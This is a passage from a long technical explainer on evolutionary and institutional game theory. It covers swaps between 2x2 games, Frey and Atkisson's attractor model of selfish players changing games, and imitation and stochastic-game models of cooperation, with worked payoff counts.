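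Swapping B's 3 and 4 produces Stag Hunt, which is already a win-win game, but players who do not trust each other can remain stuck at (2, 2). If A's 1 and 2 are then swapped, A prefers cooperating alone to joint defection, so cooperation becomes A's dominant choice. B can anticipate this and therefore cooperates too. Swapping B's 1 and 2 as well would produce the symmetric game Concord, in which cooperation is dominant for both players.

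It takes at least three swaps to get from the Prisoner's Dilemma to a game whose only equilibrium is best for both players. The Stag Hunt is the only win-win game within two swaps, and mutual defection is also an equilibrium in it.

The same three swaps can happen in any order, which gives six routes from the Prisoner's Dilemma to Anticipation. The players have very different experiences depending on the route. Only two routes pass through the Stag Hunt. If A's 1 and 2 swap first, the players enter Called Bluff, where B gets the best outcome and A gets the second-worst. If B's 3 and 4 swap next, the players enter a game with no pure equilibrium, which Bruns labels Endless.

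This matters because someone has to want the next step. Bruns warns that people can get stuck in a halfway game if one of them already has their best outcome there, and that someone might create such a game in bad faith. Chicken can get stuck this way, although it is only two swaps from Concord, one for each player, and so looks easier to solve than the Prisoner's Dilemma. After one of those swaps, the player whose ranks have changed always cooperates. The other player defects and gets a 4, the best outcome, so has no selfish reason to go on to Concord. In the asymmetric dilemma, by contrast, both players would still gain from reaching joint cooperation.

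### What a swap represents

In *Transmuting Social Dilemmas into Win-win Games*, Bruns (2010) suggests that new information, unilateral action, or deliberate redesign of institutions can change a game. Ostrom's two herders can illustrate all three. If they learn that an overgrazed meadow will take years to recover, joint overgrazing may become the worst outcome for both, which would turn their Prisoner's Dilemma into Chicken. If one herder publicly promises to hold back and would be ashamed to break the promise, only that herder's ranking of the outcomes changes. If both herders agree on a fine for overgrazing, they have redesigned the rules.

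Under Hurwicz's definition, only the fine clearly creates a new institution, so the space includes many changes of game that a theorist might not call institutional change.

In a larger example, Bruns describes how Stephen DeCanio and Anders Fremstad picked out 25 of the 144 games as possible models of climate negotiations. In all 25, both sides prefer joint cuts in pollution to joint pollution, and each side's pollution harms the other. Eight of the games have a single equilibrium that is best for both sides. In three others (the Prisoner's Dilemma and two asymmetric relatives), both sides pollute although both would prefer joint cuts. DeCanio and Fremstad concluded that which game applies depends mainly on how serious the sides think the climate risk is. Bruns adds that the 25 games form a connected region of the space, so new scientific findings or side payments could move the negotiators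 from one game to another.

Games can also change in the other direction. Bruns points out that a Stag Hunt can decay into a Prisoner's Dilemma, and Concord into Chicken, for example if people stop enforcing a rule or violations become harder to detect.

A swap is the smallest possible change in a ranking, but a small change in the rules may produce several swaps or none. Suppose that anyone who overgrazes Ostrom's meadow must pay a fine of 2. Overgrazing alone then earns a herder 9 instead of 11, and joint overgrazing −2 instead of 0, while joint restraint still earns 10 and restraint alone −1. For each herder, the top two outcomes swap places, and so do the bottom two. These four swaps turn the Prisoner's Dilemma into Concord. A fine of 0.5 would not change any ranks, so the game would still be a Prisoner's Dilemma.

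Frey and Atkisson assume that institutions change gradually and that players move one swap at a time. These seem to be different assumptions, because a modest rule that applies equally to everyone, such as the fine, can move people several swaps at once, past the intermediate games where they might have got stuck.

### Adding players

The space grows extremely fast with the number of players. With n players and two choices each, every player can rank the 2ⁿ outcomes in (2ⁿ)! ways. Renaming the players' choices gives 2ⁿ versions of every game. The number of games is therefore

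((2ⁿ)!)ⁿ / 2ⁿ.

The number of games is 24² / 4 = 144 for two players, 40,320³ / 8, or about 8 trillion, for three, and more than 10⁵⁰ for four. In an n-player game, each player has 2ⁿ − 1 pairs of adjacent ranks to swap, so a game has n(2ⁿ − 1) neighbours. That is 6 for two players, 21 for three and 10,230 for ten. A space of 8 trillion games is too large to chart in a periodic table, so Frey and Atkisson study the larger spaces by sampling games at random.

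Win-win games quickly become rare as players are added. With three players there are eight outcomes, and the chance that B's and C's best outcomes both match A's is 1/8 × 1/8, or 1 in 64. The average number of pure equilibria per game, however, is exactly one for any number of players. With n players there are 2ⁿ outcomes, and at each one every player has an even chance of having no reason to switch, so each outcome is an equilibrium with probability 1/2ⁿ. As the number of players grows, the share of games with no pure equilibrium approaches 37 per cent, and so does the share with exactly one.

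### What the ranks leave out

Ranks leave out the sizes of payoffs, which can affect what people should do. If the two herders meet every season, they could take turns overgrazing. With Ostrom's numbers, each would average (11 − 1)/2 = 5 a season, less than the 10 each makes when both hold back. If a lone overgrazer made 30 instead of 11, the ranks would stay the same, but taking turns would average 14.5, more than holding back. Bruns says that Goforth and Robinson recognised this problem and found that their topology did not lead to a unified set of solutions for repeated games.

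Comparing ranks between games is also risky, because a player who moves from an outcome ranked 3 in one game to an outcome ranked 4 in another is not necessarily better off. The fine of 2 raises joint restraint from rank 3 to rank 4, but the herders still make 10 from it. It has become their best outcome only because lone overgrazing now pays less.

The 144 games have no ties, so they do not include Matching Pennies, where each player can only win or lose, or the grazing game that Guala and Hindriks used, where a group that holds back gets 1 whatever the other group does. If the players are interchangeable, allowing ties raises the number of games from 78 to 726, according to *Visualizing 2x2 Normal-Form Games* (2024). The games with ties fit between the ones without. *Navigating the Topology of 2x2 Games* (2010) describes a tie as the result of a half-swap, which leaves a player indifferent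 between two outcomes whose order a full swap would reverse.

Bruns and Kimmich use ties to model how a convention forms. On the road, keeping left and keeping right are tied at first. Once people agree on one side, they prefer it, which breaks the tie. Lewis treated a convention as a choice between two equilibria of a fixed game, but in this model settling on one equilibrium also changes the payoffs.

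Some changes to a game can't be represented by rearranging ranks, with or without ties. If one of two players gains a third choice, there are six outcomes to rank, and the new game belongs to a separate space of (6!)² / (3! × 2!) = 43,200 games. No series of swaps leads there from the original 144. Adding a third player also moves the game to a different space. Ranks also don't show the order of moves. In Chicken, if one driver could visibly commit to keeping straight before the other chose, the other would swerve and the first would get the best outcome, even though the ranks of the four outcomes would not change.

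Frey and Atkisson acknowledge that their players therefore cannot prefer games with more choices to games with fewer, or repeated meetings to single ones. This is a serious limit for a theory of institutions. The fishers' new rules at Alanya, for example, included an annual lottery and a daily rotation, and neither is a new ranking of the same four outcomes.

### Spaces with numerical payoffs

Some researchers keep the sizes of the payoffs and build a continuous space. *Equilibrium-Invariant Embedding, Metric Space, and Fundamental Set of 2×2 Normal-Form Games* (Marris, Gemp and Piliouras, 2023) places nearly every two-player, two-choice game on a surface with two coordinates. Such a game has eight payoffs, four for each player. But to choose a best reply, a player needs to know only how much they gain by cooperating instead of defecting if the other player cooperates, and how much they gain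 if the other player defects. In Ostrom's meadow, these two gains are 10 − 11 = −1 and −1 − 0 = −1.

Doubling both gains would not change a herder's decisions, so only the signs and ratio of the gains matter. An angle on a circle can represent both. Two players need two angles, which together give a point on the surface of a doughnut. The distance between two games depends on how far each player's angle must turn to get from one to the other. The method does not work for a player who is always indifferent between the two choices, so Marris and colleagues treat games with such a player separately.

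This space can show changes too small to alter the ranks. Suppose the herders fine only someone who overgrazes while the other holds back. A fine of 0.5 turns each herder's angle by about 18 degrees, but the game is still a Prisoner's Dilemma. A fine of 1 turns the angle by 45 degrees and makes a herder whose partner holds back indifferent between the two choices. A fine of 2 turns it by 90 degrees and makes the game a Stag Hunt.

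Marris and colleagues also sort games by whether each gain is positive, negative or zero. That gives 9 patterns for each player and 81 for the pair, which reduce to 15 classes if games that differ only in how the choices and players are labelled count as the same. Eleven of these classes require at least one gain to be exactly zero, so a game drawn at random almost never belongs to them. The other four classes fill almost all of the space. Both players have a dominant choice in a quarter of it, only one player does in half, and there are two pure equilibria in an eighth and none in another eighth. The shares are the same among the 144 ordinal games.

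The two angles, however, leave out something essential to the study of institutions, which is how much one player's choice helps or harms the other. Marris and colleagues ignore this because it does not affect the other's best reply, but the harm is what makes the Prisoner's Dilemma a dilemma. The Prisoner's Dilemma and Concord belong to the same class because each player has a dominant choice in both. If the payoffs are 4, 3, 2 and 1, the two games are even at the same point once "cooperate" and "defect" exchange names. The path from the Prisoner's Dilemma through the Stag Hunt and Anticipation to Concord therefore ends in the class where it began, although the players go from their second-worst outcome to their best.

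## What happens when selfish players can change the game they are in?

A space of games shows which changes are possible, but not which ones people would make. To predict that, a theorist also has to decide what people want from a game and who chooses the next one. Frey and Atkisson do this for the space of 144 games, and deliberately make the conditions bad for cooperation. They find that half of the games in which a selfish player would be content to stay are win-win games, compared with a quarter of all games. The figure is correct and can be derived with a few fractions. The result is less encouraging than it sounds because players who start from a random game mostly end up in unequal ones.

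### How the model works

The simulation puts two players in a random game. They then go through a cycle:

1. They play the current game.
2. They compare it with its six neighbours.
3. If they prefer one of the neighbours, they move to it and start again.
4. If they prefer none of them, they stop. The game they stop in is an attractor.

To model this cycle, a theorist has to specify how people play within a game, which games they prefer (their institutional preferences), and how those preferences combine into one choice (the aggregation rule). Different assumptions give different models, and Frey and Atkisson work out one in which players are selfish.

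Within a game, the players are rational in the standard sense. If the game has one pure equilibrium, they play it. If it has two, they pick one at random, and if it has none, they play the mixed equilibrium.

Between games, a player looks for one that is stable, predictable and efficient. A game is stable if it has only one equilibrium, predictable if that equilibrium is pure, and efficient if it gives this player a payoff of 4. Frey and Atkisson warn that they use these words unusually, to describe whole games instead of outcomes. "Efficient" is especially misleading. Economists normally call an outcome efficient if nobody can do better without making someone else worse off, but here only one player's payoff counts, so Player A is indifferent between a game whose equilibrium pays (4, 4) and one whose equilibrium pays (4, 2).

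Whoever earns more in the first game becomes the focal player and chooses every game after that. If the players earn the same, one is picked at random. Frey and Atkisson compare this to regulatory capture, where the companies that profit from a set of rules gain control over the rules. They chose this arrangement to make the setting as unfavorable to fair outcomes as they could, so that nobody could attribute a fair result to goodwill or compromise.

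### Why half of the attractors are win-win

Under these assumptions, a game is an attractor if it has exactly one equilibrium, which is pure and gives the focal player a 4. Frey and Atkisson checked every game and found 54 attractors. Of these, 27 (50 per cent) are win-win, compared with 36 of the 144 games (25 per cent) in the whole space. The attractors form a single connected region, which Frey and Atkisson call a basin, so the focal player can move from any attractor to any other without giving up the 4.

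Some win-win games are not attractors. Stag Hunt, for example, has a second equilibrium in which both players hunt hares. Half of the attractors are not win-win, such as the Samaritan's Dilemma, in which a donor prefers to help whatever the recipient does. The recipient can therefore get their best outcome by leaving the work to the donor, who gets only a 3. The game is an attractor if the recipient is in control. Bruns uses it to model climate negotiations in which one side will cut pollution anyway and the other can take advantage.

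The count of 54 can be worked out by hand. Let A be the focal player. A has no reason to leave the outcome it ranks 4, so that outcome is an equilibrium whenever B has no reason to leave it either. B has one alternative there and prefers to stay in half of the 144 games, or 72. A second equilibrium is possible only in the opposite corner of the payoff table, where both players make their other choice. Each player independently prefers to stay there in half of the 72 games, so both do in a quarter of them, or 18. This leaves 54 games in which the outcome A ranks 4 is the only equilibrium.

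The same reasoning gives B's payoff. If B ranks A's best outcome 4, B will always stay. If B ranks it 3, the alternative is worse for B in two cases out of three, and if B ranks it 2, the alternative is worse in one case out of three. If B ranks it 1, B will always leave.

| B's rank for A's best outcome | All games | Games where it is an equilibrium | Attractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 36 | 36 | 27 |
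| 3 | 36 | 24 | 18 |
| 2 | 36 | 12 | 9 |
| 1 | 36 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 144 | 72 | 54 |

Player A, though selfish, therefore has to take some account of B. A wants its best outcome to last, which happens only if B has no better reply. This rules out games where A's best outcome is terrible for B, and many where it is mediocre for B.

But B does no better in the attractors than in the 108 games with a single pure equilibrium. B gets a 4 in 54 of those games, a 3 in 36 and a 2 in 18. The proportions are the same in the attractors, because B must play a best reply in any equilibrium. A's search changes only A's payoff, which is a 4 in every attractor but in only half of the 108 games. The share of games in which both players get a 4 therefore doubles.

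Frey and Atkisson also measure equality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone gets the same payoff and rises as payoffs become more unequal. For two players, it is half the gap between their payoffs divided by their sum, so (4, 2) scores 0.17. The attractors are only slightly more equal by this measure, with an average of about 0.052, compared with about 0.063 for the 108 games with a single pure equilibrium.

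### Starting from the Prisoner's Dilemma

In the Prisoner's Dilemma both players get a 2, so chance decides who takes control. Suppose it is A. Of the six neighbouring games, only Called Bluff gives A a 4. A reaches it by swapping B's 1 and 2, and its equilibrium payoffs are (4, 2).

With Ostrom's two herders, A could bring this about with a threat. B gets 0 if both overgraze and −1 if B alone holds back. If A threatens to drive off some of B's animals whenever both overgraze, B's payoff from joint overgrazing falls to −2. B then does better by holding back alone, and A makes 11. Bruns warned that people could get stuck in such a halfway game, and A, who now has a 4, does stop there.

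Frey and Atkisson's selfish player would therefore not take the three-swap path they print as an illustration, which runs from the Prisoner's Dilemma through Stag Hunt to a win-win game. The first swap gains A nothing, and the second leads to Stag Hunt, which is less stable than the game before it because it has two equilibria. *Institutional Preferences in the Laboratory* (Zhong, Jacoby and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up that Frey co-wrote, states that the simulated players put stability ahead of predictability and efficiency.

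Chicken also ends badly, because two of its neighbours satisfy the focal player and both have payoffs of (4, 2). Stag Hunt ends well. A focal player who swaps their own 1 and 2 removes the equilibrium in which both players hunt hares, so each is certain to get a 4. Stag Hunt is the only one of these three games in which selfish control produces a fair result, and it was already win-win.

### Where the players end up

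The 54 attractors are the games in which a given player would stop. To find where players actually end up, one must follow them from each starting game, with the winner of that game in control. This is easy for the 108 games with a single pure equilibrium.

| Equilibrium payoffs in the first game | Number of games | Payoffs when the players stop |
|---|---|---|
| 4 and 4 | 27 | 4 and 4 |
| 4 and 3 | 36 | 4 and 3 |
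| 4 and 2 | 18 | 4 and 2 |
| 3 and 3 | 12 | 4 and 3 |
| 3 and 2 | 12 | 4 and 2 |
| 2 and 2 | 3 | 4 and 2 (with one exception) |

In the 81 games in the top three rows, the winner already has a 4, so the players never move. Only 27 of these games are win-win, satisfying both players. Another 27 satisfy only A, and the other 27 satisfy only B. The 81 games outnumber the 54 attractors because either player can be the winner.

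In the other 27 games, the winner's rank rises to 4 and the loser's stays the same. A winner with a 3 can swap their own 3 and 4, so that both players act as before but the winner now likes the outcome best. The three games where both players get a 2 are the Prisoner's Dilemma and two asymmetric dilemmas, in which one player prefers joint cooperation to everything else. If that player takes control, no neighbouring game gives them a 4. They can reach (4, 2) in two steps if they also care about the difference between a 2 and a 3. Otherwise they stay at (2, 2).

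Of the 108 starting games, 27 lead to a win-win game, and those 27 were win-win already, so the share stays at 25 per cent after the players change games. The other 36 starting games have either two pure equilibria or none. Even if all 36 led to win-win games, the total would be 63 out of 144, or 44 per cent, and some of them, such as Chicken, do not.

Under Frey and Atkisson's own rule for who takes control, unfair endings are more common than fair ones. The winner of the first game is more likely to have done well at the other player's expense, and nothing that happens later helps the loser catch up. Frey and Atkisson are right that win-win games make up half of the attractors, but their statement that self-interested players "converge on" disproportionately fair games wrongly suggests that the process makes fair endings more common.

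### Larger groups and more choices

With more players, win-win games almost disappear. Among n players, each of the n − 1 others has a 1 in 2ⁿ chance of ranking the focal player's best outcome first, so the share of win-win games in the whole space is

2^(−n(n−1)).

In an attractor, each of the other players must also be giving a best reply. As in the two-player case, this doubles the chance that the outcome is their best, from 1 in 2ⁿ to 1 in 2ⁿ⁻¹. The share of win-win games among the attractors is therefore

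2^(−(n−1)²).

| Players | Win-win games among all games | Win-win games among attractors | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 4 | 1 in 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 in 64 | 1 in 16 | 4 |
| 4 | 1 in 4,096 | 1 in 512 | 8 |
| 6 | 1 in 1.07 billion | 1 in 34 million | 32 |

The published paper gives the first formula as 2^(−n²), which must be a mistake for 2^(−n(n−1)). The printed formula would give 1 in 16 for two players, but the same passage correctly gives 1 in 4. Its figure of fewer than one in a billion for six players also fits 2^(−n(n−1)). The printed formula is the chance that one particular outcome is best for everyone, but any of the 2ⁿ outcomes could be best for everyone.

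Frey and Atkisson also write that win-win games become rare "much more quickly" among the attractors than among all games, but the formulas give the opposite result. Going from two players to six makes win-win games about 270 million times rarer in the whole space, but only about 17 million times rarer among the attractors. The paper's practical conclusion still holds, because win-win games make up only 1 in 34 million of the six-player attractors.

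Attractors also become rarer in larger groups, because each additional player must be content with the focal player's best outcome. They make up 37.5 per cent of games with two players, about 14 per cent with three, and roughly 0.15 per cent with nine, the largest groups that Frey and Atkisson simulated. But the number of neighbours also grows very quickly, so there are far more routes to any given game.

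Frey and Atkisson are a little too pessimistic in concluding that, with many players, the process selects games that are desirable only to the player in control. At any pure equilibrium, each player gets the better of the two outcomes they could bring about by their own choice, which on average is about two-thirds of the way up their ranking, however many players there are. In a large attractor, the players not in control do as well as they would in a typical equilibrium, but it is very unlikely that all of them get their best outcome at once.

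Adding choices has a similar effect. If two players have m choices each, there are m² outcomes, so 1 game in m² is win-win. Among the attractors, 1 in m is win-win. With ten choices each, 1 per cent of all games and 10 per cent of attractors are win-win.

### Spiteful and group-minded players

In their 2019 preprint, Frey and Atkisson tried two other kinds of player, which they left out of the published version. One kind wants to earn more than the other player, like an organism in evolutionary theory that has to leave more offspring than its rivals. None of this player's attractors is win-win. The other kind wants its own group to do better than other groups, and all of its attractors are win-win.

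Both results follow almost directly from the assumptions. A win-win game with a single equilibrium pays both players a 4, so it can never satisfy someone who wants to be ahead. It also has the highest total payoff two players can reach, which is what a group-minded player wants. The result for selfish players is more informative, because they don't care what the other player gets.

The comparison also shows how sensitive the 50 per cent figure is to slight goodwill. Suppose A has moved from the Prisoner's Dilemma to the game that pays (4, 2), and feels a slight goodwill towards B that matters only when A's own payoff is unaffected. A can then swap B's 2 and 3 to reach (4, 3), and then B's 3 and 4 to reach (4, 4). Neither swap lowers A's payoff. The same method works from every attractor, so the slightest goodwill raises the share of win-win endings to 100 per cent.

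Frey and Atkisson use a weaker form of this argument to answer the complaint that their players are unrealistic. They argue that if even perfectly selfish players reach fair games, people with a slight social conscience should be at least as likely to. This is true of people with a slight social conscience, but people can also be slightly spiteful, and a player who cares a little about staying ahead will avoid win-win games altogether. The figure of one half applies to a player who is completely indifferent to how the other player does.

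### How much depends on the assumptions

One could object that Frey and Atkisson chose their players' institutional preferences instead of finding out what people want. They based these preferences partly on the economist Ken Binmore's argument that cultural evolution favours institutions that are stable, efficient and fair, in that order. In the later laboratory experiment by Zhong and colleagues, however, participants did not prefer stability on its own.

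The main count holds up quite well against this objection. If the focal player does not care about stability and wants only a best outcome that is an equilibrium, 72 games qualify, and 36 of them, still half, are win-win. If the player wants stability and predictability but does not care about getting a 4, 108 games qualify, and 27 of them, a quarter, are win-win. The doubling therefore comes entirely from the player's wish for their own best outcome, a wish few people would find implausible.

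The assumption that one player always chooses the next game is more important. In a game with payoffs (4, 2), B wants to leave but never gets to choose. If both players had a say, only the 27 win-win attractors would satisfy them both, though they might not reach one. Frey and Atkisson suggest letting a random player or a majority choose the next game. Other modellers, like Powers, have given everyone some influence through a political game. In *The cultural evolution and ecology of institutions*, players use this game to decide how severely to punish free-riders.

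The model also lets the focal player, A, change both players' ranks without effort, and B cannot resist. A's threat in the meadow would work only if A could carry it out and B could not threaten A in return. If changing the rules took effort, or if B could refuse, the model would have different attractors.

Using ranks has little effect on the count of win-win attractors. If a theorist drew the payoffs at random from a continuous range, half of the attractors would still be win-win, because only the order of the payoffs matters for the result. Ranks are a bigger problem when interpreting the results. In the meadow, B's profit falls from 0 to −1 after A's threat, but this loss doesn't appear in the model because B's rank is 2 both before and after.

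The two goodwill swaps are stranger still. For B to like holding back alone best, it would have to pay B more than the 11 that B could make as the only overgrazer. Holding back alone costs B 1, so A would have to pay B more than 12, but A makes only 11. A could instead threaten B with such heavy losses in the other three outcomes that losing 1 became B's best result. The ranks would then be (4, 4), and the model would count the game as win-win, even though the herders would make a total of 10 when they could make 20 by both holding back.

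Frey and Atkisson acknowledge that their space of games is artificial, since real people have many ill-defined choices and limited information. They argue that even the most influential applications of game theory have such shortcomings. That is a reasonable defence of a first model, but they also use the model to make some large claims about human society.

### Norms, pairs and major transitions

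Theorists who treat norms as equilibria look for a norm's origin in how people learn to play a fixed game. Frey and Atkisson think people often change the game until the difficulty is gone. People who follow a norm face different payoffs from people who do not, and once those payoffs are in place, good behaviour needs no trust or cleverness. This would also explain why most everyday dealings are uneventful.

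Their model supports part of this. The strategic difficulty disappears because every attractor has a single pure equilibrium, so at least one player has a dominant choice and the other only has to respond to it. But the conflict of interest often remains. When the starting game is the Prisoner's Dilemma or Chicken, the focal player ends up with a payoff of 4 and the other player with 2, which looks more like a norm of deference than one of cooperation.

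They also suggest that the advantages of small groups may help explain why pairs, including married couples, are so common, and why a few people tend to gain control of large organisations. Equality in small groups and inequality in large ones could follow from the numbers of games alone, "regardless of agent preferences". The claim about preferences is hard to reconcile with their preprint, in which the share of win-win attractors for two players was 0, 50 or 100 per cent depending on the players' preferences.

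Win-win games are also easier to reach than their rarity suggests. They make up less than one in a billion six-player games, but a well-meaning focal player would not be searching at random. Starting from any attractor, this player could raise the others' ranks for the current outcome one swap at a time, and that outcome would remain the only equilibrium. This would take at most 62 swaps for each of the other five players, or 310 in all.

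The counting also assumes that each player's ranking is independent of everyone else's, but real groups often form because their members want similar things. A thousand drivers want to keep to the same side of the road as everyone else, so a game that is good for all of them is easy to find, even though the formula for random games would make one extremely unlikely.

Powers, Perret and Currie (2023), in *Playing the political game*, explain differently why large groups become unequal. In their model, people negotiate to agree on rules, which takes more time and effort as the group grows. Handing decisions to a few leaders reduces that time and effort, so growth favours a change from equality to hierarchy under a wide range of conditions. If they are right, a large group that can reach agreement quickly and easily should be able to stay equal for longer. Counting games gives no reason to expect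 this. Their explanation also covers how hierarchy arises, whereas Frey and Atkisson put one player in charge from the beginning, whatever the size of the group.

Frey and Atkisson argue that when people can change their games, small differences in what they want can lead to very different institutions. Their boldest claim is that this could be a mechanism for major transitions in human evolution, when societies fundamentally reorganised themselves. Their evidence was the comparison between the three kinds of player, which is missing from the published paper. The comparison does show that a small change in preferences can greatly change which games satisfy a player. But the model has no births, deaths or competing groups, and it does not explain why preferences would change.

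## What if games spread by imitation or change with behaviour?

Frey and Atkisson's focal player looks at every neighbouring game and picks one, but people often end up in a new game without anyone surveying the options like this. A farmer may copy a neighbour's tenancy agreement because the neighbour is doing well, and villagers who overgraze a meadow this year will have a poorer meadow next year without having chosen it. Several theorists have modelled such processes, mostly by extending evolutionary game theory so that payoffs change along with strategies. Their results conflict, with cooperation taking over in some models where it would have failed in any fixed game, and collapsing in others even as the rewards for cooperating grow.

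### Copying a successful player's game

Sadekar, Civilini and colleagues (2023), in *Evolutionary game selection creates cooperative environments*, give each simulated player a strategy, which is either to cooperate or to defect, and a payoff table. A player who meets someone more successful may copy either one. Every table has the same form, and each entry is the payoff to the player who owns the choices on the left:

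| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | α − T | S |
| Player defects | T | β − S |

T is the payoff for defecting against a cooperator, and S is the payoff for cooperating with a defector. The simulations set α to 4 and β to 2. Each player starts with a random T between 1 and 3 and a random S between 0 and 2, within limits that produce four games in equal shares:

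| Game | T | S | Payoff if both cooperate | Payoff if both defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmony | below 2 | above 1 | 2 to 3 | 0 to 1 |
| Stag Hunt | below 2 | below 1 | 2 to 3 | 1 to 2 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | above 2 | below 1 | 1 to 2 | 1 to 2 |
| Chicken | above 2 | above 1 | 1 to 2 | 0 to 1 |

Harmony has the same ranks as Concord, so cooperation is the dominant choice in it.

The four entries in any table add up to α + β, which is 6. Without this restriction, a table with uniformly high payoffs would spread regardless of which behaviour it rewarded. Sadekar and colleagues checked this and found that the whole population ended up playing the game with the largest total. When the total is fixed, tables differ only in how they distribute payoffs. This also excludes one obvious reason for a real rule to spread, which is that it increases the total, as a rule that stops people fighting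 does.

The simulation repeats one step many times. It picks two players at random, a learner and a role model, and each of them plays four random opponents. They play each opponent twice, once with their own table and once with the opponent's, rather like two households that take turns hosting cards under their own house rules. The learner then reconsiders their strategy with probability p_s and their table with probability p_g. A learner who reconsiders either one copies the role model's version with probability

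Π = 1 / (1 + exp(−w(π_m − π_l))),

where π_m and π_l are the payoffs that the role model and the learner have just earned, and w sets how much the difference matters. Modellers call this the Fermi rule. If w is 1, a learner copies someone who earned the same amount half the time, someone who earned 2 more 88 per cent of the time, and someone who earned 2 less 12 per cent of the time. The learner makes the two decisions separately, and so can pick up a successful player's behaviour without the payoffs that made it successful.

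Sadekar and colleagues kept p_s at 1 and varied p_g, reasoning that environments usually change more slowly than behaviour. They simulated 2,500 players and averaged the results of 64 runs. When nobody could copy tables, about half the players cooperated in the end, however many had cooperated at the start. This fits how the simulation assigns tables, since half of the possible tables make cooperating the better choice and half make defecting better, whatever share of a player's opponents cooperate.

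When players could copy tables, the initial share of cooperators affected the outcome, even when p_g was only 0.01. At 0.1, cooperators became more common in runs where most players cooperated at the start and nearly disappeared in runs where most defected. The threshold was an initial share of about half. As p_g approached 1, runs ended with either nearly all players cooperating or nearly none.

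The last two columns of the table of games suggest why. When nearly everyone cooperates, a payoff table's success depends on its payoff for mutual cooperation. This payoff is above 2 in Harmony and Stag Hunt, so players with those tables prosper, others copy them, and cooperation becomes more rewarding still. When nearly everyone defects, Stag Hunts and Prisoner's Dilemmas spread because they have high payoffs for mutual defection. In the simulations, the games that survived were Stag Hunts and Harmony after a cooperative start, and Stag Hunts and Prisoner's Dilemmas after an uncooperative one. Chicken does badly either way because its best payoffs go to pairs who act differently.

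The surviving tables also clustered near the extremes of the permitted range, which makes the uncooperative ending less bad than it sounds. The extreme table for a population of defectors has T = 2 and S = 0, and gives a payoff of 2 for both mutual defection and mutual cooperation. Many of the tables near this point are still Prisoner's Dilemmas, but the players would gain almost nothing by switching to mutual cooperation. Their payoff is lower than in the cooperative ending, where mutual cooperation gives close to 3, but about twice the payoff of 1 for mutual defection under an average starting table.

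Copying therefore favours rules that give people high payoffs for what most of them already do. In Frey and Atkisson's process, a player can move only to a neighbouring game, while a learner who copies can swap a Prisoner's Dilemma for a distant Harmony table in one step. But no new tables appear, so learners can only choose among the 2,500 they started with.

### Fixed neighbours and well-connected players

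Sadekar and colleagues admit that it is unrealistic to expect half the population to start out cooperating, but they found that far fewer were enough when players had fixed neighbours. They put the players on a square grid, where each played with and copied only the players next to them, and then redirected some of the links to random players elsewhere.

With p_g at 0.1 and very few redirected links, everyone ended up cooperating, whatever share of players cooperated at the start. With a moderate number of redirected links, a majority could end up cooperating even when 20 per cent or fewer did so initially. This is probably because cooperators can outnumber defectors in one part of the grid even when they are a small minority overall, and the feedback between tables and behaviour can begin there. In simulations where 20 per cent cooperated initially, grouping similar games together at the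 start also raised the final share of cooperators and removed the few Prisoner's Dilemmas that otherwise survived.

Faster copying of games made the grid less useful. When p_g was 1, grids with some redirected links still did better than a fully mixed population, but by much less than with slower copying. Completely random networks did about the same as no network.

In networks where a few players have far more links than everyone else, three cooperators out of 2,500 were enough to produce about 2,000 cooperators when they were placed in the best-connected positions and p_g was 0.1. In one of the more unequal networks, these three had around 150 links each. If this carries over to people, how well connected the first adopters of a new rule are matters more to its spread than how many of them there are. But players could copy games in all of these network simulations, and networks can sustain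 cooperation even when games are fixed, so the results do not separate the effect of the network from the effect of copying games.

### Games that respond to behaviour

In a stochastic game, the players' choices in one round determine which game they play in the next, sometimes with an element of chance. Lloyd Shapley introduced the idea in 1953. *Evolution of cooperation in stochastic games* (Hilbe, Šimsa and colleagues, 2018) combines it with evolutionary game theory to study people who share a resource that their behaviour can improve or damage.

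Their simplest example has two games, both Prisoner's Dilemmas. A player who cooperates loses 1 and gives the other player 2 in the rich game or 1.2 in the poor one. If both cooperate, each therefore gains 1 in the rich game but only 0.2 in the poor one. If both defect, each gets 0 in either game. The players play the rich game after a round in which both cooperated, and the poor game after any other round.

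Suppose both players follow a strategy called win-stay, lose-shift. They cooperate if they both did the same thing in the previous round, and defect if they did different things. If one player defects once and then returns to the strategy, that player gets 2 from the defection. In the next round, both players defect because their last choices differed, and they get nothing. In the round after that, they cooperate again but are still in the poor game, and they return to the rich game only afterwards.

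| Round | Payoff for always cooperating | Payoff for defecting once |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Total | 3 | 2.2 |

Defecting once loses 0.8 overall. If the players had stayed in the rich game throughout, the third round would have paid 1, and the defector would have broken even. If they had stayed in the poor game throughout, cooperating would have earned 0.6 over three rounds and defecting once would have earned 1.4. In general, if the benefits are b₁ and b₂ and the cost is c, the players have no reason to depart from the strategy when

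2b₁ − b₂ ≥ 2c.

In a single repeated game with benefit b, the condition is b ≥ 2c. If the cost is 1 and the benefit in the poor game is 1.2, the changing game can support the strategy once the benefit in the rich game reaches 1.6. If the rich game were played on its own, its benefit would have to be at least 2.

Hilbe and colleagues simulated a population of 100 that learned by the Fermi rule, but players could copy only strategies. The population quickly moved towards full cooperation when the game could change, but cooperated little when either game was fixed. Defectors lose both because other players stop cooperating with them and because everyone moves to a poorer game.

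A richer game does little for cooperation unless players can lose it by defecting. Hilbe and colleagues tested all eight ways in which the number of cooperators in one round (none, one or two) could determine the next game with certainty. Players spent more time in the rich game under six of these rules, but they cooperated under only two. In both, mutual cooperation led to the rich game and mutual defection to the poor one. It made no difference which game followed a single defection because, as the table shows, players who follow win-stay, lose-shift both defect in the next round and get nothing in either game.

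The result was similar in a public goods game with four players. Players cooperated 90 per cent of the time if any defection immediately reduced the value of the public good to its lowest level. This fell to 77 per cent if the damage was gradual and 68 per cent if it was delayed. When the public good kept its highest value whatever the players did, they cooperated only 15 per cent of the time.

In another example, mutual cooperation in the poor game restored the rich game with a certain probability, and players earned most when this probability was intermediate. There is a similar trade-off when defection leads to a period in which nobody can earn anything. A long wait discourages defection, but it also means that players lose a lot after an honest mistake.

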